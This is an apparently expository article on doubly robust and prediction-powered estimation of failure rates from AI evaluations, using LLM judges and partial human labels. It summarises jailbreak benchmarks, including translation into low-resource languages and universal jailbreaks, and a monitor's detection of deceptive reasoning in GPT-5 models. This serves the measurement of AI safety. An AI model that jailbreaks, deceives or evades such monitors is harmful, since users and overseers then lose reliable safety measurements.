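# Doubly robust estimation of failure and capability rates from AI evaluations

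## What is estimated, and why judge verdicts alone mislead

Doubly robust estimation is a statistical method for estimating an average when a trustworthy measurement exists for only part of the data and a less reliable one exists for all of it. Statisticians developed it for surveys and medical studies with missing records. In AI evaluation the average is usually a rate, such as how often a chatbot complies with a request for help in making a weapon, how often it deceives its user, or how often an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) breaks a rule or completes a task. The method averages a prediction for every output and adds a correction computed from the outputs that people have checked. It is called "doubly robust" because, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the predictions are right or the evaluator knows the chance that each output had of being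 checked.

Such a method is needed because human labels are expensive. A language model judge prompted with a scoring guide can grade thousands of outputs for little money, where an output is one response, transcript or agent run. A person has to read each one, and in biology may need expert knowledge to tell a working protocol from one that only looks plausible. So the evaluator typically has a judge verdict (Ŷ) on all N outputs but a human label (Y) on only n of them. Both equal 1 for a failure, or for a success when measuring a capability, and 0 otherwise. We treat the human label as the truth for now, although people make mistakes too.

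### The target quantity

Before estimating a rate, the evaluator has to define what it measures. The target quantity, θ, is the share of outputs whose human label would be 1, over a stated population of prompts, users and runs. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate the company's harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. The estimate applies to conversations like those people had been having with GPT-5.2 Thinking. It does not cover people who set out to provoke harassment, for whom the rate could be far higher.

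A test set of harmful requests is a population too, though papers rarely describe it as one. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) applied the same nine attack techniques to requests from two public collections, using the same target model and judge. The model failed to refuse 58.1% of the time on one collection and 42.8% on the other. Adjusting for the mix of subjects reduces the gap to 11.4 points, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero. Each rate may be a decent estimate for the kind of requests in its collection, but neither is the model's failure rate in general.

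The unit of counting matters as much. Many studies of jailbreaks (prompts built to get a model past its safeguards) report an attack success rate, the share of requests for which at least one attempt got a harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how this rate depends on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability 1%, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Both figures describe the same model, but 1% is a rate per response and 60% is a rate per request at 90 attempts.

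The target of estimation also includes the definition of a failure. When Nguyen's team translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, the attack succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The success rate was 2.7% when a language model scored the same attack with StrongREJECT, a published rubric for judging whether an answer is specific and convincing. Nguyen's team had no full set of human labels, so the gap shows how much the two scoring methods disagree, not how often either is wrong. But they read 50 of the final responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

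### Bias, variance and coverage in a worked example

Suppose an evaluation has N = 10,500 outputs and 5% of them are failures, but the evaluator does not know this rate. People have labelled a random sample of n = 500 outputs, and a judge has scored all 10,500.

The simplest thing to do is to ignore the judge and report the share of failures among the 500 labels. One would expect 25 failures, but another random draw might hold 19 or 31. If the evaluator could repeat the draw many times, the estimates would average out at 5%, and so their bias, the gap between the average estimate and the truth, is zero. They would still scatter. Their variance is the average squared distance from their own mean, and the standard error is its square root, which puts the scatter back on the scale of the rate. For a share computed from n random labels the standard error is

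√(θ(1 − θ)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/500) = 0.0097,

or 0.97 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so a sample that happened to give exactly 5% would come with an interval from 3.1% to 6.9%. The "95%" is a promise about coverage, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. That interval is honest but wide. It cannot separate a model that fails 4% of the time from one that fails 6% of the time, and this is why evaluators want to use the other 10,000 outputs as well.

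Now the judge. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags, here 80%, and specificity is the share of non-failures that it passes, here 95%. Flags then come from two places. The 10,500 outputs hold 525 failures, of which the judge flags 420. They also hold 9,975 non-failures, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of these, about 499. Together that makes 919 flags, or 8.75% of all outputs. In general,

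expected flag rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first term collects the failures that the judge catches and the second its false alarms. Subtracting θ leaves the bias:

bias = (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ) − (1 − sensitivity) × θ.

In the example, false alarms add 4.75 percentage points to the estimated failure rate and misses subtract 1, so the estimate is 3.75 points too high. The judge passes 95% of harmless outputs, but harmless outputs outnumber failures nineteen to one, so more than half of its flags are false.

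Judging more outputs does not remove the judge's bias. The standard error of the judge's rate over 10,500 outputs is only 0.28 points, which gives an interval from about 8.2% to 9.3%. The true rate is more than thirteen standard errors below the centre of that interval, so intervals built this way would practically never contain it. With a hundred times as many outputs, the interval would shrink to 8.70% to 8.80%. Bias and scatter can be combined into one typical error, the square root of the average squared distance from the truth. This error is 3.76 points for the judge's verdicts on all 10,500 outputs, about the same as for 34 human labels drawn at random.

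Judge errors also distort comparisons between models, even when the judge's error rates are the same on both. If a developer halves the true failure rate from 5% to 2.5%, the flag rate falls only from 8.75% to 6.88%, and a model that never failed would still have a flag rate of 5%. If the judge's error rates differ between the two models, the model that fails more often can have the lower flag rate.

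The bias need not be upward. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw rate is too high when θ lies below a certain point and too low when θ lies above it. False alarms and misses cancel exactly at that point, which is

(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)).

For the judge in the example, the cancelling point is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. A validation study near the cancelling point will make a judge look better than it is. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) comes close to doing so. Its judge wrongly flagged 12 of 135 safe responses and missed 19 of 240 unsafe ones. These errors nearly offset each other, so the judge counted 62.1% of responses as unsafe, compared with 64% by the human majority. With the same error rates, the judge would report a failure rate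 of about 13% for a model that truly failed 5% of the time.

Lee's team uses estimates of sensitivity and specificity to solve the flag-rate equation for θ. This works only if the estimates are accurate for the outputs being evaluated, which is hard to achieve with safety judges.

### How safety judges err in practice

The example assumes that the judge misses every kind of failure equally often. The most detailed recent evidence against that assumption comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety research organisation FAR.AI of how well commercial models resist known jailbreaks. The study used three automatic scorers built on GPT-5.4-mini, one for compliance, one for relevance to the original request, and one for the share of listed harmful content that the response contained. A response counted as a jailbreak only if it passed all three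 thresholds. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 responses by hand.

The scorers agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of the 600 responses, but most of their errors were missed jailbreaks. They missed 58 of 246 true jailbreaks (23.6%) and wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless responses (2.3%). The triple threshold probably explains much of this difference, since a response must pass all three thresholds to count as a jailbreak. The scorers missed 20 of 60 jailbreaks in biology (33.3%, 95% interval 22.7% to 45.9%) and 5 of 44 in cybersecurity (11.4%, 95% interval 5.0% to 24.0%). The two intervals just overlap, and the size of the difference between the fields is quite uncertain.

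The figures from the 600 labelled responses depend on how the team sampled them. Two hundred were drawn at random from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two models that attacks had rarely broken in preliminary runs. The other 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, split roughly equally between responses that the scorers had flagged and responses that they had passed. This is a sensible way to find both kinds of scorer error with few labels. But the share of labelled responses that were true jailbreaks, 41%, is therefore not the success rate of any attack on any model.

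Even the miss rate depends on the balancing. The published counts imply that, among those 400 responses, the scorers flagged 194, of which 188 were real jailbreaks, and passed 206, of which 58 were real jailbreaks. They therefore missed 58 of 246 jailbreaks, or 23.6%. Suppose that in the full run the scorers had flagged one response in ten instead of about one in two, with the same shares of real jailbreaks among flagged and passed responses. The true jailbreak rate would then be about 35%, and the scorers would have missed 72% of the jailbreaks. The 72% is not an estimate, because the one in ten is invented, but the 23.6% does not carry over to the full run without accounting for how often the scorers flag responses there.

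After the first round of labelling, the miss rate was 28.5%. The team then blindly relabelled the 84 responses on which scorers and people had disagreed, and 16 of the 74 apparent misses turned out not to be jailbreaks. Relabelling only the disagreements can only increase agreement between scorers and labellers, because it leaves their shared mistakes uncorrected. The 200 responses from the two better-defended models contained no confirmed jailbreaks, so the scorers' sensitivity on such models is unknown. Timm and colleagues argue that judge error does not change the ranking of models because miss rates looked similar across models, but that comparison covers only the two weak models, Grok 4.3 (23.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%).

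A miss rate this high can also push a successful attack below a threshold. The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal in a domain if it works on at least 75% of the domain's requests. If the judge misses a third of true biology jailbreaks, an attack that worked on every biology request would score 67% on average and fail the test. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four newest models on the leaderboard, and judge error may be part of the reason. Judge error doesn't always prevent detection, since the team recorded ten expert-built universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3. The team warns that more jailbreaks may exist than its evaluation indicates.

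Other judges overcount successful jailbreaks. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six published evaluators on two sets of human-labelled responses, using the same general-purpose language model for every evaluator that needs one. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. On the second set, which has 330 responses and excludes plain refusals, the JailbreakBench evaluator reached 85.5% agreement, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were successful jailbreaks according to the human labels. The published scores imply about 55 correct flags, 30 false alarms and 18 misses, so it would report a success rate of 25.8% where people found 22.1%. The target models are old (GPT-4o mini in the second set, Llama 2 and GPT-4 among those in the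 first). Each set also comes from the inventors of one of the six evaluators, though JADES scored highest on the set that its own inventors did not build.

Judges can also report compliance rates that differ by more than a factor of ten on identical text. Across eight language-model judges, Bin Safi found rates from 1.0% to 24.8% for the same 900 responses. On a second set of 900, the small model Llama-3.1-8B reported no compliance at all. It still agreed with a stronger reference judge on 78.0% of items, because most of the responses were clear refusals that both judges labelled correctly. The small judges tended to label harmful answers "evasive" when the attack had framed them as fiction or history. Human annotators labelled a sample of about 100 responses from the first set. Weighted to represent the full set, their labels gave a compliance rate of 27.1%, compared with 16.5% for the reference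 judge on the same items. The weighting reduces the effective sample size to 59, so the human estimate has a standard error of roughly six percentage points, but it suggests that even the stronger judge undercounted compliance.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four safety judges did little better than chance against 6,642 human labels. Accuracy varied with the model under attack. On plain harmful requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for responses from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for those from a larger Gemma model. However, people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals that any judge handles well. The results therefore show how poorly judges tell another judge's correct flags from its false ones, but they are not error rates for a whole evaluation. It is also unclear how often the first judge's flags were correct,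 because the paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless labels but gives the shares as 78% and 22%, which fit those counts only if swapped.

### What published evaluations report about judge error

Surveys of neighbouring fields suggest that most papers using automatic judges do not report validating them. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined papers on text generation from four language-technology conferences. In 2025, 46% of them used a language model as a judge and 16% checked such a judge against people, which is about one in three of those that used one. (A language model extracted these figures from the papers. It agreed with human readers on 88.9% of a sample when asked whether a paper had made the check, so the 16% is itself a raw judge rate.) *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found that 14 of 61 papers on measuring the uncertainty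 of language models had validated the automatic judges of correctness they relied on. Neither survey covers safety evaluations, where practice may be better or worse.

Safety papers that validate their judges often report agreement with human labels first. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with breaches of research integrity, is a careful example. Three annotators labelled 1,000 responses, and the two judges agreed with the majority label on 90.8% and 91.5% of the cases where they could be compared, with the lowest agreement on covertly worded prompts. But agreement alone does not determine the bias in the estimated failure rate. The judge in the worked example agrees with people on 94.25% of outputs yet overstates the failure rate by three quarters, while a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 95% and miss every failure.

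Papers that report the two kinds of error separately use different denominators. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) gives a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, which are 26 and 10 of all 270 responses in the sample. Sensitivity and specificity require dividing by the true violations and the true non-violations instead, which makes both rates about 13%. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports that annotators overturned 11.33% of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts, in a sample of 76 responses judged safe and 76 judged unsafe. This figure is the share of flags that are wrong, and it doesn't measure how many failures the judge missed. Sample size is a separate limit. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) acknowledges that its 200 validated responses are too few for reliable figures by category of harm, and the biology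 result above shows why such figures are useful.

Developers sometimes publish judge error too. According to AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports deceptive reasoning in 4.8% of responses from the model o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. It also gives the monitor's precision (the share of its flags that are right) as 81% and its sensitivity as 84%. If both values held for o3, false alarms and missed cases would nearly cancel, and the true rate would be about 4.6%. But precision falls as failures become rarer, because false alarms then make up more of the flags. If the monitor raised false alarms at the same rate on both models, nearly half of its flags on GPT-5-thinking would be wrong. The true rate for that model would then be about 1.4%, and the improvement over o3 would be larger than the published figures show.

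## How predictions and labels are combined

In the worked example, the judge's 10,500 verdicts gave a biased estimate, and the 500 human labels gave an imprecise one. The doubly robust estimator uses both the verdicts and the labels. It is easiest to build from two simpler estimators, one that averages predictions and one that weights labels.

### Averaging predictions

A prediction model f turns what the evaluator can see about an output, written X, into a guess at its human label. X contains the judge verdict and perhaps other features, such as the subject or language of the request. The simplest choice is to use the verdict itself, so that f(X) = Ŷ. The estimate is then the average prediction over all outputs:

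(1/N) Σ f(Xᵢ).

This average has low variance because N is large, but any average error in f biases it by the same amount. If the predictions are the judge's raw verdicts, the average is the judge's flag rate, which is 8.75% in the example, compared with a true rate of 5%.

Individual predictions don't have to be accurate for their average to be right. In the example, 45.7% of flagged outputs and 1.1% of passed outputs are true failures. A model that predicts 0.457 for every flagged output and 0.011 for every passed one never matches a label, yet its predictions average 5%, the true failure rate. For double robustness, predictions are right if f(X) equals the true share of failures among outputs with the same features X.

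### Weighting labels

The other simple estimator ignores the predictions and uses only the labels, but it allows some outputs to be more likely to be labelled than others. Suppose the evaluator labels 250 flagged and 250 passed outputs, drawn at random within each group, much as FAR.AI's team balanced its labels for two of its models. There are 919 flagged outputs and 9,581 passed ones, so the labelling probability π is 0.272 for a flagged output and 0.026 for a passed one. The evaluator would expect about 114 failures among the labelled flagged outputs and 3 among the labelled passed ones. Failures would then make up 23.4% of the 500 labels, far above the true rate of 5%.

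Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed a remedy for surveys that sample people with unequal probabilities. It is to divide each measurement by the probability of obtaining it. Let R be 1 if an output has a human label and 0 if it does not. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ RᵢYᵢ/πᵢ,

and the method is now known as inverse-probability weighting. Each labelled output that the judge flagged stands for 3.7 outputs, and each one that it passed stands for 38.3. On average the weighted counts come to 420 failures among the flagged outputs and 105 among the passed, which makes 525 out of 10,500, or 5%. The reason is that R equals 1 in a share π of repeated draws, so R/π averages 1, and every output enters the sum with its own label on average.

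The method fails if the evaluator gets π wrong. Someone who mistook the balanced sample for a simple random one would report the 23.4%. The estimate is also noisy when π is small. In the example, each failure found among the 250 passed outputs adds 0.36 points to the estimate. The sample could easily contain none of these failures or six, which would give an estimate of 4.0% or 6.2%.

Very small labeling probabilities can produce impossible estimates. *Comment* (Robins, Sued and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulated study of 1,000 people in which one person with a recorded outcome had an estimated probability below 1/17,000 of having one. For a yes-or-no outcome, a single "yes" from that person would have put the estimated rate above 17, or 1,700%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 and, according to *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang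 and Schafer, 2007), often improves precision. This adds a small bias that shrinks as the number of labels grows.

### The doubly robust formula

The doubly robust estimator starts from the average prediction and uses weighted labels to estimate how far off it is:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [ f(Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) ].

Every output contributes its prediction, f(X). A labelled output also contributes its residual, Y − f(X), divided by its labelling probability. The residual term is multiplied by R, which is 0 for an unlabelled output, so the missing label doesn't affect the estimate.

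Suppose a judge reviews ten outputs, flags outputs 1 to 4 and passes the rest. Its verdicts serve as the predictions. The evaluator draws four outputs at random for labelling, so each output has probability π = 0.4 of being labelled, and each residual is weighted by 1/0.4 = 2.5. The draw picks outputs 1, 2, 5 and 6. Output 1 is a false alarm, and the judge was right about the other three.

| Output | Prediction f | Human label Y | Contribution f + (R/π)(Y − f) |
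|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 2.5 × (0 − 1) = −1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | none | 1 each |
| 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 each |
| 7 to 10 | 0 | none | 0 each |

The contributions add up to 1.5, so the estimate for the ten outputs is 0.15. The average prediction is 0.40, and the one false alarm among the four labelled outputs represents 2.5 false alarms among all ten, so the estimator subtracts 0.25. Starting from the labels gives the same result. One of the four labelled outputs is a failure, a rate of 25%, but the judge flagged 50% of the labelled outputs and only 40% of all outputs. Because the labelled sample contains too many flagged outputs, the estimator lowers the 25% by ten points, to 15%.

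An estimate of 15% cannot be exactly right for ten outputs, whose true rate must be a multiple of 10%. Unbiasedness is a property of the average over repeated draws, and here it is possible to check all of them. Suppose that output 3 is a real failure, output 4 is another false alarm and the judge missed nothing, so that the true rate is 20%. There are 210 ways to choose four outputs out of ten:

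| False alarms among the four labels | Number of draws | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 40% |
| 1 | 112 | 15% |
| 2 | 28 | −10% |

The average over the 210 draws is exactly 20%, although no single draw gives 20%. The estimates scatter widely, and the judge doesn't improve precision here because it makes as many mistakes as there are failures. The share of failures among the four labels alone would be 0%, 25% or 50%, in the same 70, 112 and 28 draws, which is the same amount of scatter.

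Negative estimates of a failure rate are hard to avoid. Robins and his co-authors consider the case where each unit's outcome is recorded independently with a known probability. They show that every exactly unbiased estimator, leaving aside those that depend on the order of the data, is the doubly robust formula with some choice of f (f = 0 gives inverse-probability weighting), and that none is certain to stay between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no outcome. An evaluator who needs every estimate to stay in that range must therefore accept a little bias. Estimates seldom fall outside the range with hundreds of labels and a failure rate of several percent, but this becomes a practical problem when failures are rare.

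### Why one correct part is enough

The estimator's bias has a simple form. Let π*(X) be the true chance that an output with features X gets a label, and π(X) the chance that the evaluator assumes. Let m(X) be the true share of failures among outputs with features X. Assume that failures and non-failures with the same features are equally likely to get a label.

Now take all the outputs with some particular features X. Their predictions contribute f(X). A share π* of them get a label, their residuals average m − f, and the formula divides those residuals by π, so the correction contributes (π*/π)(m − f) on average. The right answer for these outputs is m, and the average error is therefore

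f + (π*/π)(m − f) − m = (π*/π − 1)(m − f).

Averaging over the whole population gives

bias = E[ (π*(X)/π(X) − 1) × (m(X) − f(X)) ].

The bias is an average, over outputs, of the product of two factors. The first factor is zero if the assumed labelling probabilities are right, and the second is zero if the predictions are right. The estimator is called doubly robust because either condition is enough to remove the bias, however large the errors in the other component.

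The balanced sample of 250 flagged and 250 passed outputs shows both kinds of protection. The true rate is 5%. The table gives the average estimate for three choices of f, first with the true labelling probabilities and then with π = 500/10,500 for every output, which wrongly treats the sample as a simple random one.

| Predictions | True π | Wrong π |
|---|---|---|
| 0.457 if flagged, 0.011 if passed | 5.0% | 5.0% |
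| 1 if flagged, 0 if passed | 5.0% | −17.8% |
| None (f = 0) | 5.0% | 23.4% |

When the assumed labelling probabilities and the predictions are both slightly wrong, the product of their errors is usually small. If the true labelling probabilities are 10% higher than the assumed ones and the predictions are two points too low, the bias is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points. But the correction can also make the estimate worse. An uncorrected average of predictions has a bias of −1 times the average of m − f. The correction replaces the −1 with π*/π − 1, which exceeds 1 once the true probability is more than twice the assumed one. In the table, the true probability for flagged outputs is 5.7 times the assumed one, and the estimate with raw verdicts is off by 22.8 points, compared with 3.75 points without the correction.

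The derivation requires failures and non-failures with the same features to be equally likely to get a label. Suppose the labels come from user complaints, and users complain mainly about real failures. If X doesn't capture what prompted the complaint, the labelled residuals no longer average m − f and the bias formula doesn't hold.

### When the evaluator draws the labels

If an evaluator uses a random number generator to choose which outputs to label, the choice can depend only on the features of the outputs that the evaluator built into it. The evaluator also knows π exactly, so the half of the formula that relies on π is correct by design. This is the most useful case for AI evaluation, and it is easier than the medical studies for which statisticians developed much of the theory.

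Kim (2026) bases a proposal on this point in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. Kim describes a common practice in which experts label a convenient set of outputs, the evaluator checks that the judge agrees with them well enough, and the final estimate then uses the judge's scores alone. Kim proposes that the judge score every output, experts label a random subsample, and the doubly robust estimator combine the two. The estimate then stays valid even if the model that predicts expert labels from judge scores is wrong.

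When every output has the same chance of getting a label, statisticians call the labels not collected "missing completely at random". Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the estimator with raw verdicts is then unbiased at any sample size, however inaccurate the judge. The estimator with equal labelling probabilities is now called prediction-powered inference (PPI). In *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, Lee and Kim (2026) prove a version of this result that assumes less. They treat the outputs and their true labels as fixed, as in the table of 210 draws, so the only randomness comes from the evaluator's own draw, and the proof needs no assumption about how the AI system or the judge behaves.

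In the example with 500 random labels, a typical draw contains 24 false alarms and 5 misses. The average residual is (5 − 24)/500, or −3.8 points, so the estimate is 8.75 − 3.8 = 4.95%. Replacing the judge with a coin flip would still give 5% on average, because the flip would flag half of all outputs and the correction from the labels would subtract an average of 45 points.

With the plain formula, bad predictions leave the estimate unbiased but can add noise. The coin-flip judge would make the standard error about two and a half times what the 500 labels give without any judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives the usual view that bad predictions leave the inference valid and merely fail to improve efficiency, which is too generous to the plain formula. *PPI++* (2023) addresses the added noise by tuning how much weight the predictions get.

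The guarantee requires that the evaluator fix f before seeing the labels. A judge is fixed if its prompt and threshold were final before the labelling began. If the evaluator reads the 500 labels, rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees with them, and then uses the same labels for the correction, the residuals on those outputs will be smaller than on the other 10,000. An evaluator who wants to train f on the labels needs a procedure in which no label is predicted by a model trained on it. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) proposes one.

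It also requires that the labelling go as planned and that every output have some chance of being labelled. If annotators skip the longest transcripts, or the ones they find too disturbing, those outputs had a lower chance of getting a label than the design specifies. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, applies the doubly robust formula to adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the model's earlier answers. The selection rule determines each question's probability of being chosen. But some adaptive tests always choose the most informative question, so every other question has probability zero at that step, and weighting cannot correct for answers the test could never have collected.

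### When the labelling probability has to be learned

Often the labelled outputs are not a random sample. The labels may come from user reports, or from reviewers who opened whichever transcripts looked interesting. The evaluator then has to estimate π from the features of labelled and unlabelled outputs, and both halves of the formula may be wrong. Bang and Robins (2005) recommended the doubly robust estimator for routine use in such settings because it gives the analyst two chances to get a nearly correct estimate.

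Kang and Schafer tested that advice on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 units each, with a true mean of 210 and about half of the outcomes missing. When either the outcome model or the missingness model was correct, the standard doubly robust estimator had a typical (root mean square) error below 2. When the analyst saw only distorted versions of the variables that determined the outcomes and the missingness, both models were wrong, although their fitted values correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct models and the usual checks revealed little. The estimator's typical error was then 157, while averaging the regression predictions gave an error of 1.7. A few enormous weights caused much but not all of this error, since the estimator's median error was also worse, at 5.3 compared with 1.2.

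In their reply, Robins and colleagues argued that the simulation was unusually favorable to plain regression. They reran it with the observed and missing halves swapped, and every doubly robust estimator they considered then outperformed the regression. But they agreed that no estimator is reliable when a few units have most of the weight. For such data, they advised varying both models and reporting how much the estimate changes, or not estimating the mean at all. Evaluators who design their own labelling can avoid the problem by keeping every π well above zero.

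### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

Kang and Schafer trace the formula to the survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who in 1976 added inverse-probability-weighted residuals to the average prediction from a regression. They knew the probabilities from the survey design, as Horvitz and Thompson had, and used the regression to improve precision. When the predictions are fixed in advance instead of fitted to the sample, survey statisticians call the result the difference estimator.

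In *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed* (1994), Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently developed a more general version. Their estimators handle data missing "either by design or happenstance" and cover regression coefficients as well as averages. In this literature the method is called augmented inverse-probability weighting, because it adds a prediction term to the weighted data. Bang and Robins credit Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins (1999) with proving that it is doubly robust.

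In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied the idea to evaluating language systems, as far as they knew for the first time. They wanted to estimate the average human rating of systems that summarise news articles or answer questions. The cheap scores came from automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. They paid crowdworkers to rate a large set of outputs so that they could compare methods on the same data. From each human rating they subtracted a scaled version of the metric, centred so that its average over all outputs was zero. This left the expected average unchanged and reduced the variance when the metric and the ratings were correlated. Algebraically, this is the doubly robust formula with equal labelling probabilities and the scaled metric as f.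 The scaling protects against a useless metric, on the same principle as the tuning in *PPI++*.

To reach a given precision, the method needed only 7% to 13% fewer human ratings than a plain average. Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator using the same metric could do better in the worst case, so they were limited by the quality of the metric and the ratings. On the question-answering task, about three quarters of the distinct correct answers scored below 0.5 on ROUGE, and for one system the metric's correlation with the human ratings was only 0.31. Halving the number of ratings requires a correlation of at least 0.71. The ratings were also noisy, because raters often disagreed about the same output. Each rating would have been worth 1.4 to 1.7 ratings in a plain average with the existing metrics and noise-free ratings, and 2.4 to 7.3 with a perfect metric and the existing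 raters.

The 7% to 13% figure is a poor guide to what an evaluator can expect today because language-model judges, unlike word-overlap metrics, can assess meaning. Noisy labels still impose a limit, since even a perfect judge cannot determine how lenient or strict the average annotator is. Only more labels can make that estimate more precise.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its current name. To see how PPI relates to the doubly robust formula, set every labelling probability to n/N, as in a simple random draw of n outputs. Each weight 1/π is then N/n, and the correction becomes

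(1/N) Σ Rᵢ (N/n)(Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)), where the sum on the right runs over the labelled outputs.

The N cancels, leaving the average prediction over all outputs plus the average residual over the labelled ones. Lee and Kim make the same point in survey terms, describing PPI's correction as the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average residual.

The original paper averages the predictions over only the unlabelled outputs instead of all outputs. In the ten-output example, the judge flagged two of the six unlabelled outputs, so this version gives 33.3 − 25 = 8.3% instead of 15%. Both versions are unbiased. Averaging over all outputs gives the failure rate among the labelled outputs plus (1 − n/N) times the adjustment that the original makes to that rate. With n = 500 labels among N = 10,500 outputs, this factor is 0.95, so the choice hardly matters.

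For a failure rate, PPI uses the existing difference estimator, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that it resembles augmented inverse-probability weighting. PPI did change the setting. Much of the survey literature had derived intervals for models fitted to the same sample, whereas PPI takes a predictor that someone else trained on other data and assumes nothing about its quality, which fits a language-model judge well. Angelopoulos and colleagues also supplied intervals that hold at any sample size, alongside the usual large-sample ones, and extended the method to some cases where the labelled data come from a different population.

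Their main contribution was to extend the method from averages to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. Suppose people score the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 100 and the evaluator wants the median score. For any candidate value, say 30, the share of responses that people would score at 30 or below is an average of zeros and ones, so the evaluator can estimate it from judge scores and a correction in the usual way. If the confidence interval for that share includes one half, 30 stays in the confidence set for the median. Repeating this for every candidate value gives the whole set. The same procedure would work for the median number of steps an agent takes before it first breaks a rule, provided it breaks one in every run.

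## How judge quality sets the precision

When the evaluator chooses at random which outputs humans label, the doubly robust estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is. A single estimate can still be far from the truth. The better the judge's verdicts predict the human labels, the smaller the error tends to be, and the fewer labels the evaluator needs for a given precision.

### The variance formula

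Suppose the evaluator knows every labelling probability π and has fixed f in advance. Adding and subtracting the human label in each output's contribution turns the doubly robust formula into

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [ Yᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ − 1)(Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) ].

The average of the Yᵢ is the estimate that the evaluator would get by labelling everything. The rest is noise from labelling only some outputs. R/π equals 1/π with probability π and 0 otherwise, so R/π − 1 averages zero and has variance 1/π − 1. It averages zero whatever the label is, so this noise is uncorrelated with the average of the Yᵢ, and the two variances add up:

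Var(θ̂) = (1/N) [ Var(Y) + E( (1/π − 1)(Y − f)² ) ].

Kim uses this variance to plan studies. The Var(Y)/N term would remain even if people labelled every output, because the outputs are a sample from the target population of prompts and runs. An evaluator who cares only about these outputs can drop it. The other term comes from the missing labels. It is large when labels are scarce (with one label per 21 outputs, 1/π − 1 is 20) and when residuals are large, and it is zero if the predictions are perfect.

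The formula assumes that the outputs are independent and that the evaluator decides separately for each one whether to label it. If the evaluator instead draws exactly n labels at random, adding a constant to every prediction changes nothing, because the constant cancels between the average prediction and the average residual. Only the spread of the residuals then matters:

Var(θ̂) = (1/N) [ Var(Y) + (N/n − 1) Var(Y − f) ].

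*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent result that is exact at any sample size.

The evaluator can estimate every quantity here from the data. With separate labelling decisions, the evaluator computes the N contributions f + (R/π)(Y − f), takes their sample variance and divides it by N. With a fixed number of random labels, θ̂(1 − θ̂) estimates Var(Y), and the sample variance of the labelled residuals estimates Var(Y − f). The square root of the resulting variance is the standard error, which gives the interval as before.

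### Why raw verdicts can make things worse

In the running example, the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, 5% of the 10,500 outputs are failures, and people have labelled 500. The variance of a human label is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the predictions are the raw verdicts, a residual is −1 for a false alarm, 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The judge is wrong on 5.75% of outputs and the average residual is −0.0375, so the residuals have variance 0.0575 − 0.0375² = 0.0561. The standard error is then

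√( (0.0475 + 20 × 0.0561)/10,500 ) = 0.0106,

or 1.06 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone gave 0.97 points, so adding 10,500 verdicts from a judge that is right 94% of the time has made the estimate less precise.

The variance of a difference explains this result:

Var(Y − Ŷ) = Var(Y) + Var(Ŷ) − 2 Cov(Y, Ŷ).

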